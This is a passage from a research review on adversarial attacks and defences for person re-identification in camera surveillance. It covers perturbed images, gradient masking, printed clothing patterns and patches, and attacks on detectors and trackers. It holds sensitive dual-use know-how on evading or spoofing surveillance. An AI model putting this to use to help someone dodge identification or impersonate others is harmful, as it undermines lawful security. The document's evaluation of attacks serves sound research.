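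Even with the full defence, accuracy varies widely between people. The standard deviation of 22.7 points mentioned earlier comes from this model, and Zhou and colleagues say that the baseline's results vary even more. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one person in six would have an mAP below 45%. But these figures almost certainly describe searches without an attack, because the average of 67.6% is so close to the model's clean mAP. They show that a defended model retrieves some people poorly, but not whether the same people are also the easiest to hide. That seems likely, because a true match that barely outranks the impostors would fall behind them after only a small perturbation.

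The protection transfers poorly to a new dataset. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and attacked its searches on another, again with a budget of 8. When the model was trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, mAP was 19.1% on clean images and 6.2% under FNA, with a rank-1 of 12.9%. With the datasets swapped, mAP was 21.9% on clean images and 7.9% under FNA. The low clean scores account for much of the weakness under attack, but not all of it, because the model keeps 47% of its clean mAP on the dataset it was trained on and only 32% to 36% on the other. An operator who installs a defended model in a new building should therefore expect little protection from an attacker with access to the model's parameters.

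Attackers without that access do much less harm. Perturbations made on six undefended surrogate models lowered the defended ResNet-50's mAP on Market-1501 from 68.5% to between 62.6% and 67.3%. But Zhou and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker could train a defended surrogate, whose features probably respond to more of the same patterns as the target's. They did not test this, or a generator built for transfer like the one that did considerable damage in Gong and colleagues' test.

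### Have the attacks been strong enough?

A defence can appear to work only because the attack failed to find a perturbation that would have succeeded. This happens most easily when the defence makes gradients uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. Zhou and colleagues' results pass two simple checks for gradient masking. White-box attacks do far more damage than transferred ones, and a larger perturbation budget allows more damage than a smaller one.

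The evaluation is also fairly lenient. It uses three fixed attacks of 16 steps each, all on queries and with the Euclidean distance. One is the attack used in training, and the other two are closely related to it. Zhou and colleagues report no attack adapted to the defended model, and none with more steps or several random starts. They ran every experiment three times and reported the best result without the spread, so gains of one or two points from single components are hard to distinguish from chance.

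An attack adapted to the defence might well do better than FNA. Pulling an image towards the farthest person suits an undefended model, whose features move a long way. If a defence limits that movement, aiming at the nearest impostor may work better because the features have less distance to cover. Bouniot and colleagues found a hint of this on an undefended model, where pulling towards the farthest person was less effective than pushing when the budget was small. The defended mAP of 32.0% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the model's mAP under the strongest attack with this budget.

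Defences that process the image before the search need even more care. Gong and colleagues' defence mixes greyscale and sketch versions into the training photos, without using attacked images. In use, it shrinks and enlarges each photo several times to break up the perturbation. With re-ranking, the model kept an mAP of 80.3% under SMA, and the resizing contributed 23 of those points. But resizing by interpolation is a linear operation that an attacker can include when computing the gradient. They reply that varying the sizes at random would still protect the system, but they do not test this. An attacker could average the gradient over many random sizes.

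A similar doubt applies to *CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a transformer that also uses camera positions. The paper reports an mAP on Market-1501 of 96.5% on clean images and 31.8% after a 20-step attack with a budget of 4, compared with 1.2% for TransReID under the same attack. This robustness would be remarkable, because the training objective contains no term for attacked images and the model loses no clean accuracy. The paper says that the model's attention and margins disrupt gradient-based perturbations. That could mean that the features are robust or only that the gradients are unhelpful to an attacker, and two fixed attacks on 1,000 images are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

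In November 2026, Kira and colleagues ran a stricter test on place-recognition models. On one dataset, they raised the number of attack steps from 100 to 500 and separately tried three starting points, but neither change affected the defended model's rank-1. A very large budget of about 32 reduced it to zero, as it should if the gradients are informative. They did not test transferred attacks or attacks without gradients.

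They also limited the clean cost in advance, to five points of rank-1 on the validation data. Ordinary adversarial training produced no model within this limit. Their own method did, with the help of an extra loss term, the anchor:

$$\lVert f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $f_0$ is the frozen original model and $x'$ is the attacked query. The term trains the new model to place the attacked photo where the original model placed the clean one, so it preserves the old distances while adding robustness. On the validation data, rank-1 accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets of 2 and 4, rose from zero to 47.3% for one model and 55.3% for another. The limit did not hold on two test sets with large changes in season or lighting, where accuracy on clean photos fell by 17 to 24 points.

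Starting from a large pretrained model may reduce the compute needed for robust person re-identification as well. In general image search, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that the ordinary version of CLIP falls almost to zero mAP under attack, while adversarially trained versions keep a much higher mAP and lose little on clean images. For person re-identification transformers, *RobusTReID* computes the features of clean and attacked images along separate paths, with an extra token for the attacked ones, and reports no obvious loss of clean accuracy.

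## What image-file experiments leave out of real surveillance

Nearly all the results so far come from experiments that change an image file and pass it straight to the network. In a working system, someone who walks past the camera doesn't control how the camera compresses the video, how a detector finds them and crops the frame, or how the system resizes the crop before it computes a feature vector.

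### Who could alter the file

A digital attack needs write access to the query or the gallery. Bai and colleagues name two groups with a motive to alter gallery images: criminals who want to hide in a database, and people with sensitive identities who need protection from tracking. Neither group normally has that access. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024) points out that people under surveillance can rarely reach the captured images, and often don't know when a camera is filming them or whether it records visible or infrared light.

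An employee, a maintenance contractor or a network intruder could have write access to the stored images. But they could also delete the images or swap them for others, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. The main advantage of perturbing the images instead is that the record still looks complete.

An attacker can alter the query image more easily if investigators start from an outside photo, such as one from a social media profile, because whoever published the photo could have perturbed it beforehand. This would only disrupt searches that use that photo. If the query comes from the surveillance footage itself, the person can't perturb the image file in advance. *advPattern* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) assumes that operators search stored footage only after an incident, so nobody knows beforehand which image will become the query.

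### Cropping, resizing and compression

An attacker who alters a stored crop knows exactly which pixels the system will use. If the attacker alters a whole video frame instead, the detector's box may cut the perturbation in an unexpected place, and resizing then blends neighbouring pixels.

*Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* and *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) tested whether perturbations survive such processing. Both used JPEG compression at quality 60 and a defence called randomization. In its original form, randomization resizes the image by a random amount and pads the edges, which roughly imitates a detector's shifting box. The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 of BOT, a global ResNet-50. The attackers had no access to BOT, and the budget was 8.

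| Attack | No processing | JPEG | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| MetaAttack | 26.3% | 57.9% | 67.8% |
| Mis-ranking | 46.3% | 51.2% | 43.3% |
| Ding and colleagues' universal perturbation | 42.9% | 57.4% | 48.5% |
| Modality unified attack | 29.4% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Textual inversion attack | 22.0% | 27.8% | 26.6% |

Some attacks survive image processing better than others. After JPEG compression, the textual inversion attack still causes 88% of its original loss in mAP, while MetaAttack causes only 44%. MetaAttack is much stronger than mis-ranking on unprocessed files but weaker than it after compression, so researchers who test only unprocessed files can misjudge which attack is the greater threat. Randomization even makes mis-ranking slightly more damaging.

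These tests cover universal perturbations and perturbations made by generators, but not those computed for a single photo using the target model's gradients. The closest evidence on those comes from the previous section, where a defence that coarsens pixel values and smooths the image barely helped against the strongest white-box attack. JPEG is also only a rough substitute for the compression used in surveillance video, which usually works across frames as well as within them.

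Wang, Wang and colleagues, who developed the mis-ranking attack, also tried their perturbations on a commercial service. They found no public re-identification service, so they used Baidu's Human Detection and Attributes service, which lists characteristics of people in a photo. They perturbed and uploaded photos from Google of people with backpacks, and the service classified the people as having no backpack.

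The paper shows six successful examples, with budgets of 20 to 40, but doesn't report how many attempts failed. The examples show that some perturbations survive an upload and the service's processing. They don't show that a commercial search would fail, because the service doesn't rank images. Losing a backpack label is closer to a change of predicted class, which doesn't necessarily affect a ranking.

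### Detectors and trackers

Re-identification can only find people whom the detector has already found. Benchmarks skip this detection stage, although most recent work on physical attacks concerns it. *AdvTiles* (2026) presents camouflage clothing that evaded several person detectors with an average success rate of 86.2%, and also reports physical tests of the clothing. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), groups of two to four volunteers evaded detectors that combine visible and thermal images, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested one outfit on two wearers against several defended detectors.

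A detector has many chances to find the same person. If clothing hides its wearer in 86.2% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames is $0.862^{10}$, or about 23%. For 25 frames, roughly a second of video, it is about 2%. The true chance is higher because real frames are far from independent, and a pattern that works in one frame will usually work in the next. Even so, the success rate per image is a poor guide to whether a person can cross a camera's view unseen. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) makes the same objection to much of the literature, and adds that few studies vary the camera and distance enough or measure whether the system keeps track of identities.

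Clothing made to fool a detector might help re-identification. If the detector still finds the wearer in a few frames, the crops show an unusual full-body pattern, which could make the wearer easier to match across cameras. None of the three clothing studies measured this.

Many systems run a tracker between detection and re-identification to link the detections of one person within a video. In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked two trackers with printable patches. The patch makes the detector report a false person who overlaps the real one, and the tracker may then give the real person's identity number to the false detection. They tested the attack on four video datasets and with printed patches in the real world.

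*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) notes that the usual measure of success for tracking attacks counts any change in a person's tracking number, even if nobody else takes over the old number. A new number only breaks the track, and re-identification may repair the break by comparing appearance. If two people exchange numbers, the system may store photos of both under one identity, which would be worse for later searches. However, these studies attack tracking within a video, not searches across cameras.

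### Many frames, several queries and re-ranking

In video re-identification, the query and the gallery entries are sequences of frames, as *Few-Shot Deep Adversarial Learning for Video-based Person Re-identification* (2019) describes. A simple system averages the feature vectors of all $T$ frames. If an attacker alters some of them and shifts their vectors by $v_t$, the average moves by

$$\Delta\bar f=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{altered}} v_t .$$

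Altering 5 frames out of 100 therefore moves the average by at most a twentieth of the largest single shift. An attack on video has to shift most frames, and in similar directions so that the shifts don't partly cancel out. Ding and colleagues' universal perturbation does this, but it is still a digital attack with access to the whole file. On the defence side, *Adversarial Self-Attack Defense and Spatial-Temporal Relation Mining for Visible-Infrared Video Person Re-Identification* (2023) trains a video model on adversarial samples that it generates itself, mainly to handle variation in people's appearance.

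An operator can also search with several photos of the same person. If only one is perturbed, it does little harm because the operator can use the results from the clean photos. The attacks in earlier sections mostly assume one query at a time, so they don't test this easy countermeasure.

Re-ranking nearly doubled the mAP of Gong and colleagues' undefended model in at least one test under attack. This is probably because perturbing the query doesn't change how close the true matches are to each other, so if one stays near the top, it can pull up the rest. But Zhong and colleagues stress that re-ranking depends heavily on the quality of the first list. If an attack pushes every true match far down, re-ranking has only images of other people to work with.

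### Infrared cameras, larger galleries and human review

Many cameras switch to infrared at night, so a search may have to match a colour photo to infrared ones. The modality unified attack was weaker in such searches. Perturbing the colour query reduced average mAP across four models from 60.1% to 45.5%, compared with a fall from 76.7% to 33.8% when all the photos were in colour. Perturbing an infrared query used to search colour photos reduced mAP more, from 56.1% to 28.8%. For models that combine colour, near-infrared and thermal images of each person, mAP fell from 61.4% to 22.9%, but the attacker had to alter all three images.

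A city-wide gallery would make it easier for an attacker to push true matches far down the ranking, but probably harder to impersonate a chosen person, because more people would compete with that person for the top places. The physical tests below used far fewer people than a city's cameras would record.

Image-file experiments also leave out the operator who looks through the ranked results. The operator still recognises a true match on reaching it in the list, because the perturbation that fools the network is too faint to see. Evasion is more likely to go unnoticed when the top results look like the person in the query, since otherwise the operator may suspect a fault and try another photo. Neither rank-1 nor mAP measures this resemblance, and the literature appears to contain no experiments with human operators. Software could do part of the checking. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack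 Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (2021) presents a detector for perturbed images, but standard attack benchmarks don't include one.

### Patterns printed on clothing

An attacker who wears an adversarial pattern on their clothing doesn't need write access to the image files, because every camera records the pattern. *advPattern*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, was the first physical attack on re-identification, and in 2024 Su and colleagues still named it as the exception among digital attacks. It covers two kinds of attack. An evading attack aims to stop the system from matching the wearer's photos from different cameras. An impersonation attack also aims to make the system match the wearer to a chosen person.

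Evading re-identification with a pattern worn on clothing is hard because the same pattern appears in both the query and gallery photos. An ordinary logo would make those photos easier to match. An adversarial pattern has to affect the network's features differently enough from one camera to the next that the wearer's photos move apart in feature space.

The researchers set up three cameras on campus streets and collected 10,800 crops of 30 people. Five of the 30 wore printed patterns at 14 positions, about 4 to 10 metres from the camera. The gallery contained 12 images of the wearer from the other cameras, plus images of the other 29 people and of 750 people from Market-1501.

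Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that the evading attack cut rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%, with mAP averaging 25.2%. In the impersonation attack, the chosen person ranked first in 47.1% of searches. Digital versions of the patterns worked better, reducing rank-1 accuracy to 4.2% on new images against the model used in the physical evading test, so printing and filming the pattern weakened the attack.

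The headline drop in rank-1 accuracy, from 87.9% to 27.1%, compares results from two different tests. The 87.9% is the model's score on the whole campus dataset, while the 27.1% is the printed average of 14 results from the physical test. Those results actually average 25.7%. At every position in the physical test, the remaining rank-1 accuracy and the reported drop add up to 100%, so the wearers apparently always ranked first without the pattern. Using 100% as the starting point makes the attack look stronger, and the corrected average does not weaken the finding.

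The sample of five wearers is a bigger problem. Each position had 100 queries, but every rank-1 figure is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each wearer either always or never evaded the search at a given position. A difference of 20 points between two positions may therefore come from a single person. The table gives six of the 14 positions.

| Distance | Angle | Wearer still ranked first (evading) | Chosen person ranked first (impersonation) |
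|---|---|---|---|
| 4.39 m | 24.2° | 0% | 40% |
| 5.38 m | 42.0° | 0% | 40% |
| 8.20 m | 12.7° | 20% | 20% |
| 8.07 m | 42.0° | 60% | 80% |
| 8.84 m | 37.6° | 80% | 40% |
| 9.65 m | 34.0° | 40% | 20% |

Evasion works less well at longer distances. At the nine positions closer than 8 metres, searches ranked the wearer first 13% of the time on average, compared with 48% at the five positions farther away. The researchers attribute the weakest results to a combination of distance and a wide angle, which makes the pattern harder for the camera to resolve. A wide angle alone did little to weaken evasion, since at 5.38 metres and 42° the wearers evaded every search. Impersonation shows no clear trend with distance. It failed completely at one position 6.26 metres away but worked in 80% of searches at several others, some nearer and some farther.

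Someone who walks past a camera passes through many of these positions, and the system can store crops from all of them. An operator who searched with a frame from 8.84 metres would probably have found four of the five wearers. The mAP also suggests that the true matches were not far down the lists. At 4.39 metres, no search put the wearer first, but mAP was still 18.9%. A list would score about that if every fifth image near the top were a true match. With such a list, an operator who looked at the first ten results would often find the person.

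The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters and has already taken photos from each surveillance camera's viewpoint. The researchers left black-box attacks to future work. Both target models date from before 2019 and had rank-1 accuracy below 78% on Market-1501, so the results may not apply to current systems.

Su and colleagues' later attack avoids the first assumption because it uses no feedback from the target model. They tested patterned clothing on three people, in searches between visible and infrared photos, against a common baseline model called AGW. The gallery contained 20 people. Without the clothing, rank-1 was between 70% and 85% and rank-5 was 100%. With it, rank-1 fell to 0% for all three people in both directions, and rank-5 fell to between 5% and 15%. A random order would put a true match among the first five in roughly a quarter of searches, so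 the clothing seems to have pushed true matches down the ranking rather than just making the order random.

Each of those figures comes from only 20 tests, and the study doesn't break the results down by distance or angle. It also has no control with ordinary patterned clothing, so some of the effect could come from wearing any conspicuous print. The 2026 study of visible-thermal detectors offers a more informative comparison because it included ordinary clothes and random patterns, but it tested only detection.

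### Patches on bodies and faces in a 2026 study

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* reports evasion results for whole-body photos, despite the word "Facial" in its title. The experiment digitally pastes a patch made by a generator into the query image. On Market-1501, the patch reduced mAP from 90% to 0.4% on the network used in training, and from 72% to 0.4% on a ResNet-50 that the generator had not seen. A random patch reduced these scores only to 75% and 68%, so covering part of the person accounts for little of the drop.

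A natural-looking patch, which someone might wear without attracting attention, was much less effective. It left the unseen ResNet-50 with an mAP of 43%, and the first result was still correct in 87% of searches, compared with 97% without a patch. Making the patch three times smaller also weakened the attack, raising mAP from 0.3% to 60%. The study leaves physical tests to future work, so its finding of near-total evasion applies to large, conspicuous patches in image files.

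The impersonation results are for face recognition, where the attack succeeded in 27% of attempts against FaceNet and 54% against a ResNet-50. An attempt counted as successful if the similarity to the chosen person exceeded a fixed threshold, which is a weaker condition than that person coming first in a ranking. With FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the chosen person from 18% to 48%, but the similarity to the real person was still 69%. In a gallery with photos of both, the real person would usually still rank higher.

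Face recognition is a good test case for the mathematics of an attack because it also compares feature vectors of people who were not in the training data, and an attack can push those vectors apart or pull them together in the same way. But it is a poor guide to success rates, because the images are so different. A face photo is usually sharp, frontal and aligned, and shows features that change little over the years. A pedestrian crop may show a person from behind at 128 by 64 pixels, and the network relies heavily on clothes. A patch on a jacket covers part of what identifies the person, while a patch on a face leaves most of the identifying features visible, so evasion may be easier for bodies than for faces. Impersonation could be harder or easier for bodies, depending on how similar the two people's clothes already are, and the study did not test it.
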